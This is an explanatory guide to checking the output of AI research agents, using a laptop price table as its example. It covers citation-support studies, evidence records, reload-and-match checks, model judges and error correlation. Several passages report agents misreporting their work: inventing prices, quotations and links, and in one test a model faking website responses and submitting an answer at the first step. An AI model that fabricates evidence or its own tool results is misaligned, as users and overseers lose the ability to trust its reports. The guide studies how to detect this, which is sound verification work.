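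Both studies were too small to rule out a real gain in accuracy. Their participants also probably checked more carefully than people do in everyday use. Those in Zhang and colleagues' study knew that a researcher was watching and that their job was to submit the correct answer, and some in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study said they wouldn't normally put in as much effort.

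## Checking each claim against its source

Ordinary code can do much of the checking that readers skip. It can open every source page for a 100-cell table, search for each reported value and list the cells a person should check. This works best if the agent saved its evidence when it first read each page.

### Existence, presence and support

A claim with a link raises three separate questions:

- Existence: is there a page at that address?
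- Presence: does the page contain the value?
- Support: does the page back up the claim as worded?

Suppose the agent reports that a new laptop 7 with 32 GB costs €899 including VAT. The shop's page for laptop 7 has these prices:

```
New
16 GB: €899 incl. VAT
32 GB: €1,049 incl. VAT

Refurbished
16 GB: €749 incl. VAT
32 GB: €879 incl. VAT
```

The link opens and the page contains "€899", so the claim passes the first two tests. It fails the third because €899 is the price of the 16 GB version.

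A source can also support only part of a claim. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, gives such claims partial credit. If the page listed €1,049 without mentioning VAT, it would support the price but not the words "including VAT".

### How often citations support their claims

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports from web searches and then checked the citations. Their second test asked only whether the page was on the right topic, which is easier to pass than containing the value. These are some of the results, in percent:

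| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

A reader who opens a few links and glances at the pages would find almost nothing wrong. The grading in the last column may be too strict, though, because a claim failed if the model judge's verdict was uncertain, and a citation at the end of a passage counted as the source for all the uncited sentences before it.

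The share of facts that the sources supported also fell as the agents searched more. When the researchers raised the limit from 2 tool calls to 150, it dropped from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. An agent that researches 20 laptops in one long run may therefore cite less accurately than one that starts a new run for each laptop.

Other studies give very different figures, partly because they count partial support differently. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations to real biomedical papers. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases and partly supported it in another 46.7%, so the support rate is 37% or 84% depending on whether partial support counts. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found support for 47.1% of the cited statements it could score in Google's AI Overviews on medical questions. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*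 (2026) cites a study in which only about 11% of 98,020 claims lacked sufficient support.

None of these studies covered shop prices. A table cell contains a shorter claim than a sentence of medical advice, so fewer parts of it can lack support.

Invented web addresses are less common and much easier to fix. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked links from ten models and research agents, most of which are now old. Between 5% and 18% of the links didn't open. Between 3% and 13% of all the links also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of web pages, which suggests that those pages never existed.

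The researchers then let three models check their own links with urlhealth, an 83-line tool. GPT-5.1's share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6%, and the other two models' shares also ended below 1%. In an earlier trial, the smaller gpt-5-nano kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged.

### The evidence record

To check a value later, code needs to know where the agent found it and under what settings. For the correct price of laptop 7, the evidence record could look like this:

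| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The number or words in the report | 1,049 |
| Unit | Currency, tax and billing period | Euros including VAT, single payment |
| Quoted text | The page's exact words around the value | "32 GB: €1,049 incl. VAT" |
| Header path | The headings that apply to the value | Laptop 7 > New > 32 GB |
| Address | The full address, with any settings in it | The shop's page for laptop 7, with the 32 GB version selected |
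| Capture time | When the tool copied the page | 2 December 2026, 14:10, Vienna time |
| Location and filters | Settings that can change the page | Delivery to Vienna, not signed in, no filters |
| Screenshot | An image of the page as the agent saw it | A saved file showing the price, headings and delivery country |

The model has to supply the value, unit, quotation and header path, but the browser or fetch tool should fill in the other fields, such as the capture time and address. In one of Han's tests, a model wrote an entire run in a single reply, including fake responses from the website, and submitted an answer at the first step. If that model had also filled in the capture time and address, it could have invented them too.

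The quotation should include enough words to identify the value. "€1,049" alone might match another product or an advert. "32 GB: €1,049 incl. VAT" rules out the 16 GB version, but it still needs the header path to show that the laptop is new.

The best time to save the quotation is when the agent first reads the page, before it writes any notes. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through three research systems in which agents pass information to one another. In one of them, Nvidia's AI-Q, 3.8% of the snippets copied from single pages had errors, compared with 62.0% of sentences in summaries of several pages. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a snippet only had to be faithful to its page, while a summary also needed the right citations.

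The researchers then gave the main agent the original snippets instead of another agent's notes and told it to avoid uncited information. Citation recall, the share of claims supported by their cited sources, rose by 5%.

### The reload-and-match procedure

With a complete record, a program can check each claim in six steps:

1. Reload the page in a live browser with the same location, version and filters, and force a new copy. If the result is an error, a block page or an empty shell, stop there.
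2. Normalize the page and the record. Remove extra spaces, ignore capitals, and convert "€1,049.00", "1.049,00 €" and "EUR 1049" to the same number and currency.
3. Search the page for the quoted text.
4. Compare the value. If the quotation is on the page, its amount must equal the one in the agent's report. If it isn't, replace the amount with a placeholder and search under the same headings for "32 GB: [any amount] incl. VAT".
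5. Test ranges and totals. Add a warning if a laptop costs €8.99, or if price plus delivery doesn't equal the reported total.
6. Label the claim as matched, changed, missing or unreachable.

To normalize numbers, the program needs the page's language or country, because "1.049" means one thousand and forty-nine on a German page and just over one on an English page. If the page shows dollars and the agent reported euros, the program should reload the page with the right location instead of converting the price, since shops often set separate prices for each country.

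AIBuilder Marketplace compared ChatGPT's answers about software prices with saved pricing pages. For HubSpot, two of ChatGPT's amounts matched only in another currency, and 12 others weren't on the page.

The program also needs a rule for how closely two numbers must agree. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, describes four kinds of match:

- the numbers are identical
- they agree after rounding to a set number of decimal places
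- they agree after a change of scale, such as "2K" for 2,000
- they differ by less than a set tolerance, and the report says "about" or something similar

For the last kind, a reported number v passes against a reference value v* if:

|v − v*| ≤ max(δ, ρ|v*|)

Here δ is a fixed tolerance and ρ a proportional one. Suppose the shop raises the price from €1,049 to €1,099, but the agent still reports "about €1,049". With ρ at 5% and no fixed tolerance, the report would pass, because any price from €1,044.05 to €1,153.95 would be accepted. Prices should therefore match exactly, though some tolerance is reasonable for a claim such as "about 11 hours" of battery life.

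### What to do with each label

Each label calls for a different response:

| Label | Result | What a person should do |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | The quotation is on the page and the values agree | Check that the claim is about the right laptop, version and conditions |
| Changed | The same words now have a different value | Compare with the saved screenshot, then use the new value |
| Missing | The page loaded, but the program found no evidence for the value | Search the saved copy, and delete the value if it isn't there either |
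| Unreachable | The program couldn't read the page | Open the link in an ordinary browser, and treat the value as unchecked until then |

The program can label a claim as "changed" even when the price has stayed the same. If the agent invents the quotation "32 GB: €899 incl. VAT", for example, the program won't find it, but the search with a placeholder will find €1,049 and label the claim as changed. If the saved copy also shows €1,049, the agent got the price wrong from the start, and its other values for that laptop are worth checking more closely.

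The program can make this comparison itself by running the same search on the saved copy. A match there shows that the agent received the text, and a match on the reloaded page shows that the text is still current.

Each value in an agent's answer needs its own label showing whether it appears in the source. In AIBuilder Marketplace's test, the answer about the web host Kinsta gave ten amounts. Nine were on Kinsta's page, but $675 was not. A single label for the whole answer would either hide the doubtful amount or cast doubt on the other nine.

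### Invented and incomplete quotations

A model that can invent a price can also invent a quotation to support it. Searching the page for the exact quotation exposes the invention, because the result depends only on the page's text. Wang (2026), in *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, used this check on facts that a model had taken from descriptions of plants and animals. It rejected 15% of about 6.8 million values because the quotation was not in the source word for word. Checks of ranges and allowed values rejected only about 0.1%.

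Some of the rejected quotations may have been slightly miscopied rather than invented. The filter was also imperfect. A later search found the exact quotation for only 90.1% of the saved values that had one, although every saved value should already have passed the same test.

How often models misquote depends on the model and probably on the instructions. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) asked models for parents' own words but didn't tell them to copy the words exactly. Only 46.9% of GPT-5.4's quotations matched exactly, or 59.4% ignoring punctuation.

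*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a medical test that did demand exact copying, in which 97.4% of GPT-5.4's quotations matched. Some smaller models did much worse. Only 69.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations matched, even though the check allowed for differences in capitals and formatting.

Searching the source for a quotation is much more reliable than asking a model to confirm it. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models notice when a legal text cites the wrong page. In about two thirds of the errors they missed, the models claimed that the page stated or directly supported the point. In 92% of the hard cases that GPT-5 missed and that included a quotation, the quoted words were not on the cited page, so a simple text search would have flagged the error.

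Even a genuine quotation may not support the whole claim. Zhang and colleagues asked 14 models 222 medical questions and told them to quote clinical guidelines for every claim. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. In one case, it recommended aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy, with a quotation that gave the dose and the purpose but not the starting week.

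Most of the missing support was elsewhere in the text the model had read. When the researchers searched that text for it, Opus 5's share of supported claims rose to 85.1%. Most models also did better when told to quote support for every part of a claim.

Short claims seem to have less of this problem. In a sample of 100 of Wang's saved values, which excluded sensitive topics such as toxicity, the quotation supported every value. A laptop's price is a similarly short claim, but a shop's page can list several versions of a laptop, while each of Wang's source texts described only one species.

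### What the procedure catches and misses

The procedure is good at detecting values that have no evidence or no longer match it. It can't detect a mistake that is already in the page or was there when the agent chose the page:

| Error | What happens |
|---|---|
| An invented price | Caught, unless the same words and number happen to be on the page |
| A stale price | Caught, unless the reload also returns an old copy |
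| A miscopied digit | Caught, because the report and the quotation disagree |
| A true quotation about last year's laptop | Passes |
| A monthly price that requires yearly billing | Passes if the quotation leaves out the condition |
| A price for the wrong country | Passes if the reload uses the same wrong location |
| "In stock" on a page that is wrong | Passes |
| A laptop missing from the list | Passes, because it has no record to check |

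Mistaking one version of a laptop for another is the hardest of these errors to notice. If the agent opens the page for last year's version of laptop 7, the address, quotation, header path and even the screenshot will all match the report. Recording the manufacturer's part number helps, because the program can compare it with the one on the shopper's list. The header path helps when the agent opens the right page and reports the wrong figure, such as the refurbished price as the price of a new laptop, but only if the program can identify the headings.

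Checking a claim against its source page can't reveal that the page itself is wrong. Another language model had written Wang's source texts, so the check could confirm that a fact was in the text but not that it was true of the plant or animal. On a shopping page, the basket test is a better check because it doesn't rely on the same label.

### Systems with built-in checks

Some systems run checks like these before a person sees the result. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *BaRA*, describe an agent that collects text, images and videos from websites. After a model has extracted the items, a program opens the page again in a separate browser session. For each image or video, it checks that:

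- the address appeared on the page or in the browser's network log
- the file downloads
- the file is of the right type
- the agent hasn't already collected it from the same site

The program records the result of each test and the reason for any rejection. The researchers measured the effect by switching the checks off on 50 websites they had built for the purpose. They compared the collected items with the correct ones, and the accuracy is the number of items in both sets divided by the number in either:

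| Items | Accuracy without checks | Accuracy with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Videos | 65% | 98% |
| Images | 84% | 96% |
| Text | 94.7% | 95.2% |

The improvement was tiny for text, which matters most for prices. Few text errors were left to remove, and the text check is also very loose. If the exact text isn't on the page, the program accepts any passage where at least a tenth of the distinct words across the two texts appear in both. "32 GB: €899 incl. VAT" and "32 GB: €1,049 incl. VAT" share four of six distinct words, or 67%, so the wrong price would pass easily. Prices need an exact match, though loose matching can work for descriptions.

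*OpenNovelty* (2026) is a system that assesses the originality of research papers. If it concludes that an earlier paper undermines a claim of originality but can't find the supporting quotation, it automatically withdraws that conclusion. A shopping agent could similarly replace a price it can't find in the source with "not confirmed".

Tripathi's design takes another approach, using code instead of the model to write every price. Tripathi tested the data source on 21 live product pages, and a second scraping service found the same result on every page. This is encouraging evidence for the source, but it doesn't test the whole agent. The second service also used US internet addresses, so the agreement is little evidence of the prices a shopper in Vienna would see.

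Six of the 21 pages had no price, or an unclear seller or size, and Tripathi excluded them from the comparison with the models' answers. Code that inserts prices needs a way to report such cases, or it might insert the first number it finds.

Solatorio's protocol allows the model to write numbers, but each one needs a reference to a stored record of its subject, date, value and unit. The program that displays the answer looks up the record and adds a "verified" mark only if the numbers match. It shows all other numbers without the mark or with a warning. The model can't produce the mark by writing "verified" in its answer, because the program ignores such text when placing marks.

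This guarantees that every marked number matches a record under the chosen rule, but the record may be wrong or the sentence may misuse it. If the model writes "a refurbished laptop 7 costs €1,049" and refers to the record for a new one, the number is still marked. A number without a reference stays unmarked even if it is correct, so a model that often omits references can make most of a good answer look unverified.

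### Pages that won't reload

Reloading fails if the shop blocks the program, the page needs a login or the offer has disappeared. None of these failures shows that the agent was wrong. *CompareDR* has an explicit rule that failing to obtain a source does not count as a contradiction.

A link may also lead to a real page even if a program can't check it. After urlhealth checked the links in the models' answers, 10% to 20% remained "unknown", mostly because of blocks, paywalls and unclear responses. Rao and colleagues opened 600 of these links in a real browser and found that 89% were live or led to a page that existed but blocked the program. Deleting every claim whose page the program couldn't reach would remove many claims with real sources.

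A dead link is also weak evidence that a reported price was wrong. Shops often remove pages for products they no longer sell, and a public archive may have no copy from the right day. So the agent should save a timestamped screenshot when it first reads the page. If the offer page disappears on 3 December, the screenshot can still show that laptop 7 cost €1,049 on the afternoon of 2 December.

A screenshot can also preserve a value that a text search would miss. Han found sites that hide digits with custom fonts, so a visitor sees normal numbers while the page code contains unrelated characters. On one site, this affected only 3.5% of a line, but his agent needed that part. A text search would wrongly report such a value as missing.

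The screenshot has to come from the same visit in which the agent read the value, because a later one may show a different price, location or selected version. The screenshot should also include the headings and delivery country, which may require a second image on a long page.

Saving the page text along with a screenshot makes the evidence searchable. A fetch tool that never displays the page can save only the file it received, so an agent that uses one needs a live browser to take screenshots. To save time, the agent can open only the most promising laptops' pages in the browser, but it should read the prices again there so that the screenshot and the reported price come from the same visit.

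## Using a second run or another model as a check

A shopper who doubts the agent's table can run the agent again and compare the results, or ask another model to review the table. If two runs both give €1,049 for laptop 7, the match supports that price only to the extent that the runs' errors are independent, because the same cause can mislead both runs into giving the same wrong price.

### What a match proves

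Suppose each run gets 5 of the 100 cells wrong. Three of those errors have a shared cause, such as a converter that shifts a row of headings, and both runs report the same wrong value. The other two are slips, which fall on different cells in each run. Comparing the tables then gives:

- 93 cells that match and are right
- 3 cells that match and are wrong
- 4 cells that differ

About 4 of the 100 cells differ, and about 3 of the 96 that match are still wrong. The shopper reduces the errors from five to three by looking up the four cells that differ.

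A third identical run would help settle those four cells, because two runs would usually outvote the one with the slip. But it would repeat the three shared errors. A run that reads the pages in another way might not. Suppose it uses screenshots and also gets five cells wrong, but shares only one error with the first run:

| Comparison | Cells that differ | Matching cells that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
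| Two identical runs | 4 | 3 of 96 (3.1%) |
| Three identical runs | 6 | 3 of 94 (3.2%) |
| One text run and one screenshot run | 8 | 1 of 92 (1.1%) |

The screenshot run gives the shopper more cells to look up but leaves fewer errors undetected. It would help even if it were less accurate. If it made eight errors and shared one of them with the other run, 11 cells would differ and only 1 of the 89 matching cells would be wrong.

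Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both are wrong is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.5% of the time. If the first model also makes every error the second makes, both are wrong 5% of the time. In the shopper's example, the two identical runs are both wrong in 3% of cells, compared with 0.25% if their errors were independent, so the error correlation ρ is about 0.58.

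### Where shared errors come from

Two runs can have several things in common:

- The same model may misread nested headings in the same way, or make the same guess about battery life.
- The same cached page can give both runs the same old price, even in a new chat.
- The same converter may remove the same headings each time.
- The same misleading source, such as an outdated review, can mislead different models.
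- The same settings may produce prices for the wrong country in both runs.

Repeating a question mainly tests how consistently a model answers it. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed answers that students had collected by asking models each question 50 times. In 77% of the results on difficult multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but about as accurate. These are old models answering without web pages, so the 48% doesn't apply to shopping, but it shows that consistency is weak evidence that an answer is right.

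Checking an answer with a different model helps less than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer or with the same architecture were more likely to give the same wrong answer. More accurate models were also more likely to do so, even when they came from different developers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, lower than the best single model's 90.5%.

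Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel is worth. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number is:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.391, so they count as about 2.2 independent judges. By the same formula, the shopper's two identical runs count as 1.27 independent runs, and a third run raises that only to 1.39.

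In Kohli's main task, models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, which is similar to checking whether a page supports a claim. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong on about 9% of items. Some of those errors are debatable, because the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people who often disagreed with each other.

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairing models from different families reduces shared errors. In one test based on the models' internal activations, this pairing lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and that share rose slightly when the activations were read another way. A more accurate second model may therefore be a better choice than a less accurate one from another developer.

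Agreement between models can still be useful. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel was unanimous and wrong on only 6 of 198 science questions. The researchers set two aside and found that the other four errors came from shared conventions or assumptions, such as reporting a chemical quantity per mole. Two shopping agents could make the same kind of error if both assumed that a price includes VAT.

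New evidence can change an answer when asking again without it does not. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) tested medical questions on which all eight answers in the first round agreed. On three sets of questions, 13.4% to 22.3% of these unanimous answers were wrong. Asking again with retrieved evidence against the answer overturned 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. Telling the model to argue the other side, without new evidence, overturned none of 746 answers.

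For the shopper, a price from the basket or the manufacturer's own shop is therefore a better check than asking "are you sure?", provided it is for the same product and conditions. But most of the wrong medical answers remained wrong even with new evidence.

### When disagreement isn't an error

Two runs can differ without either being wrong, especially if the request has many good answers. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026), researchers gave one commercial research agent the same request ten times. They compared pairs of reports by dividing the number of items that appeared in both by the number that appeared in at least one. The median was about 0.12 for the organisations and other names the reports mentioned, and just over 0.01 for the pages they cited.

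Two different lists are no cause for concern if the shopper asks for "some good laptops". But if the request is for every laptop with 32 GB under €1,100, a difference means that at least one list is incomplete or includes a laptop that doesn't qualify. Combining the lists may fill some gaps. In the study, even the tenth report added new names.

### How a model judge works

A model judge is an AI model that decides whether an agent's answer is correct or supported. It usually costs less than a second run because it reviews pages the agent has already found. The basic procedure is:

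1. Split the answer into claims, such as one price for one laptop.
2. Give the judge the saved page text or screenshots for each claim.
3. Ask whether that evidence supports the claim, and have the judge quote the relevant words and headings.
4. Record a separate verdict for each claim, with "can't tell" as an option.

*WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) includes the full instructions for a judge of this kind. It presents a collection of nearly 300,000 tasks for training web agents, with GPT-4o as the judge. Before the agent starts, GPT-4o turns each task into a list of facts to check. For a laptop search, these might be "32 GB version", "new" and "price including VAT".

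The judge first discards any of the agent's screenshots that are unrelated to the task, though it is instructed to keep a screenshot when in doubt. It then decides whether the remaining screenshots confirm each fact on the list, without considering the agent's answer. If the task names a particular item, the screenshots must show "that exact item (not a similar one)".

The other check is for invented information. The judge lists the claims in the agent's answer and looks for each one in the screenshots. Its instructions include a warning that agents frequently make up answers. The judge fails the whole answer if even one claim is unsupported. If the agent says it couldn't find something, the judge checks whether the screenshots are consistent with that.

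In one example, the task asked which food groups the Whole30 diet programme eliminates and why. Given only the task description, the judge passed the agent's answer. With the list of facts, it passed the food groups but failed the reasons, because they were too general and the screenshots didn't support them. A person also judged the answer wrong.

On 80 runs that people had also judged, adding the list made all three judge models more accurate. It also made GPT-4o stricter, so it rejected more correct answers.

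These instructions could still let a misread table through. The agent might report €899, the price of the 16 GB version, as the price of the 32 GB version. The screenshot contains both prices, so it would satisfy the list of facts, and a judge that only looks for the number would miss the mismatch. Asking the judge to state the headings for each value makes this less likely.

A judge also needs to see how the agent reached its answer. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into successful runs of a simulated support desk. A judge that saw only the request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged. It flagged the same runs just as often without the faults, so it was not detecting them. When told to check each step, the same model caught every one of these faults and raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs. Real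 websites are much less orderly than this simulation, so a perfect score is unlikely there.

### How often judges agree with people

Xue, Qi and colleagues introduced Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on live websites, in 2025. Its judge, WebJudge, identifies the key points of a task, selects relevant screenshots, and uses these and the agent's actions to judge whether the task succeeded. Its verdicts matched human judgments 85.7% of the time in early tests. WebJudge doesn't use the agent's final answer because it might be invented. This works for a task such as putting a laptop in the basket, but it means WebJudge doesn't check the price that the agent reports to a shopper.

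*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer judge, the Universal Verifier. It writes its criteria before seeing the run and selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. It also scores the run with and without the screenshots, which can expose claims the agent invented.

They compared it with WebJudge and with WebVoyager's judge. In the table, the false-pass rate is the share of failed runs that the judge accepted, and the false-fail rate is the share of successful runs that it rejected. All figures are percentages:

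| Judge and model | False pass, 140 internal runs | False fail, 140 internal runs | False pass, 106 Online-Mind2Web runs | False fail, 106 Online-Mind2Web runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45 | 24 | 60 | 12 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10 | 44 | 28 | 18 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22 | 33 | 40 | 12 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7 | 57 | 26 | 29 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1 | 32 | 8 | 31 |

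Giving the older judges a stronger model reduced false passes but increased false fails. The Universal Verifier had the fewest false passes, yet it rejected nearly a third of successful runs. Online-Mind2Web is the fairer test because the researchers developed their judge using the internal runs. But only about one in six Online-Mind2Web runs succeeded, so its false-fail rates are rough estimates based on few runs.

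If these rates applied to single cells, the Universal Verifier would on average accept 0.4 of the five wrong cells in the shopper's table and reject 29 of the 95 correct ones. WebJudge with o4-mini would accept two wrong cells and reject 11 correct ones. The shopper would have to look up the rejected cells, about 34 with the Universal Verifier and 14 with WebJudge.

Giving the judge different evidence can also improve it. NavEval, the judge in *WebRetriever*, also receives the requests the browser sent to the site, which can reveal a filter that isn't visible in a screenshot. It agreed with people on 97.0% of Online-Mind2Web runs, compared with 84.7% to 87.2% for versions of WebJudge. On WebRetriever's own tasks, NavEval reached 91.2% agreement, while WebJudge reached 81.0% with the same model and less with others.

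A judge's overall agreement with people can be misleading when most runs fail. People judged that agents succeeded on only 21.1% of WebRetriever's basic navigation tasks, so a judge that marked every run as a failure would agree with them about 79% of the time. The researchers don't report separate false-pass and false-fail rates for NavEval.

Other studies from 2026 do report both kinds of error, but for different mixtures of runs:

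- A judge modelled on WebJudge in *StructAgent* (2026) agreed with people on 86.0% of 150 web tasks, with 7 false passes and 14 false fails.
- In *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail*, a judge that had the correct answers accepted 1 of 43 wrong answers and rejected 1 of 7 correct ones.
- In *CUA-Universe* (2026), which tests agents on 16 applications, 5 of the 480 runs the judge accepted were only partial successes. Of 480 runs it rejected, 25 were full successes.

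A shopper doesn't have the correct answers that the judge in *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* used. People can also miss errors. Reviewers changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly all from success to failure, when Rosset and colleagues showed them the Universal Verifier's reasoning.

Gorbett and colleagues describe a way to find some errors without knowing the right answers. The shopper asks the judge about two opposite claims separately, for example that laptop 7 costs more than laptop 8 and that it costs less. If the prices differ, exactly one claim is true, so a judge that accepts both has made an error. The test misses the error when a judge accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. It exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models in a pair accepted, depending on the set-up.

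### When scoring scripts are wrong

Many benchmarks score runs with a script instead of a judge, for example by comparing the agent's answer with a stored one. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 runs marked as failures across five benchmarks and found that 23 of the verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases the agent had succeeded, and in seven the task itself was broken. Another five verdicts were unclear.

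The errors varied with the type of check. On WebArena, answer matching wrongly rejected 5 of 23 runs, including one in which the agent had correctly listed five book recommendations. On AssistantBench, which uses the open web, 5 of 23 tasks were broken by problems such as dead search engines and CAPTCHAs. The researchers found no wrong verdicts among 24 runs on WorkArena, where scripts check specific records and fields.

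The audit covered only failures, so it can't show how often scripts accept wrong results. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) checked every run that passed the scripts of another benchmark, OSWorld-Verified, and found no false passes. But the scripts had rejected about 35 successful runs. One script checked for a new column only in position C, although the agent had reasonably put it in D.

Dong and colleagues had two models review all 150 runs. People then reviewed every case on which the models disagreed and 30 on which they agreed. The other 46 verdicts rest on the models' agreement alone, so some errors that both models made may remain. Removing the screenshots changed 12 of one model's verdicts and 13 of the other's. The number of wrongly rejected runs they found also fell, from 14 to 8 for one model and from 10 to 6 for the other.

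### When judges score tables

A model acting as a judge can give a useful overall assessment and still be bad at choosing between two similar tables. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite convert 748 images of tables into HTML. The same model then scored each version from 0 to 100, listed its errors and produced a revision, repeating this seven times. A separate program compared every version with the correct table.

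On the 476 financial tables, average similarity to the correct version fell from 0.792 to 0.772. The final version was worse than the first for 41.6% of these tables and better for 23.9%. On the other 272 tables, which came from a wider range of documents, the average barely changed.

The judge gave two different versions the same score in 49.1% of pairs on the financial tables and 37.5% on the others. When Kim had the judge score the same version three times, all three scores matched in only 68.6% of cases. No method of using the scores to choose a version did better on both sets of tables than keeping the first one.

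On 99 financial tables, revising without the judge's comments lowered quality about as much as revising with them, so the comments weren't the main cause of the damage. In another test without comments, severe damage fell from 3.6% of financial tables to 0.8% when the model was told to preserve the table's structure unless the image clearly showed an error.

Some changes may matter less to a reader than the similarity score suggests, because the score also depends on how the reference table uses HTML. For a shopper, a request to "check and improve" the whole table could damage correct cells. It is safer to keep the original table, have the judge flag individual cells, and use ordinary code to check that no rows, columns or unflagged values have changed.

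### When a second opinion is worth its cost

Code should handle any question that has an exact answer, and a judge is useful when the answer depends on meaning:

| Question | Suitable check |
|---|---|
| Does the quoted price appear on the page? | Code |
| Does "send it back within a month" support "30-day returns"? | A judge with the page text |
| Does "billed yearly" apply to this price? | A judge with the table and its notes |
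| Is the page itself wrong about the battery life? | A different source |
| Did the agent miss a cheaper laptop? | A second run with a different search |

*Fara-1.5* uses the Universal Verifier on live websites and combines code with a judge on simulated ones. On the simulated sites, a program lists what the agent changed in the site's database, and a judge decides whether those changes match the task. The researchers prefer this method where possible because it makes fewer labelling errors. A shopper can't see a real shop's database, but code can still find the relevant passage first so the judge has less to check.

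More elaborate judging isn't always more accurate. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared WebJudge with a simple judge on tasks in phone apps, using GPT-5-mini for both. WebJudge used 70,700 tokens per run and was 87.6% accurate, while the simple judge used 3,500 tokens and was 90.8% accurate.

The number of separate calls also affects how much input the judge has to process. In *MyPCBench* (2026), the judge reviews all of a run's screenshots, up to 100, once for each criterion. With an average of 6.5 criteria per task, that can mean about 650 images per run. For the shopper's table, sending a 2,500-token page separately for each of 100 claims would take about 250,000 tokens. Sending each of the 20 pages once, with its five claims, would take about 50,000, and the judge could still give a separate verdict on each claim.

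A complete second run costs about as much as the first, so it makes most sense when the agent may have opened the wrong page or missed one. The shopper should give the second agent a different source or reading method and not show it the first agent's answer. If the results differ, the logs can help the shopper find the cause. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) checks whether two runs differ in their tools or document collections, their searches, their reasoning, their number of retrieval steps, or only their final text. The shopper should compare part numbers if one agent opened the page for last year's laptop, and check the table's headings if both agents read the same page but reported different prices.

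## Deciding how much to check

A spot check compares some of a table's cells with their pages, and the choice of cells depends on the purpose. Estimating how reliable the whole table is requires a random sample. A shopper who wants to make sure that the few values behind a decision are right needs to check those particular cells, such as the price and stock of the laptop they are about to buy.

One sample rarely does both jobs. A random sample of ten cells out of 100 has a 90% chance of missing the price of the chosen laptop. If the shopper instead checks ten suspicious-looking cells and finds four errors, that doesn't mean 40% of the table is wrong. Similarly, IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008), an international standard for finding pests in shipments, allows plant inspectors to look where pests are most likely, but they then can't state an infestation rate for the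 whole shipment. People who pick a random sample by hand can favour some cells without noticing. A spreadsheet's random number function avoids this.

### How many random checks

If a share p of the cells in a very large set is wrong, the chance that n random checks find no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this has to be 0.05 or less, so:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

With 5% of cells wrong, the result is 58.4, so the shopper needs 59 checks.

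A small table needs fewer. If exactly 5 of 100 cells are wrong, 45 checks miss them all only if all five are among the 55 unchecked cells. The chance of that is:

55/100 × 54/99 × 53/98 × 52/97 × 51/96 ≈ 4.6%

With 44 checks it would be 5.1%, so 45 is the minimum. The IPPC standard lists the number of checks for other cases:

| Share of cells wrong | 100 cells | 1,000 cells | Very large set |
|---|---|---|---|
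| 5% | 45 | 57 | 59 |
| 2% | 78 | 138 | 149 |
| 1% | 95 | 258 | 299 |

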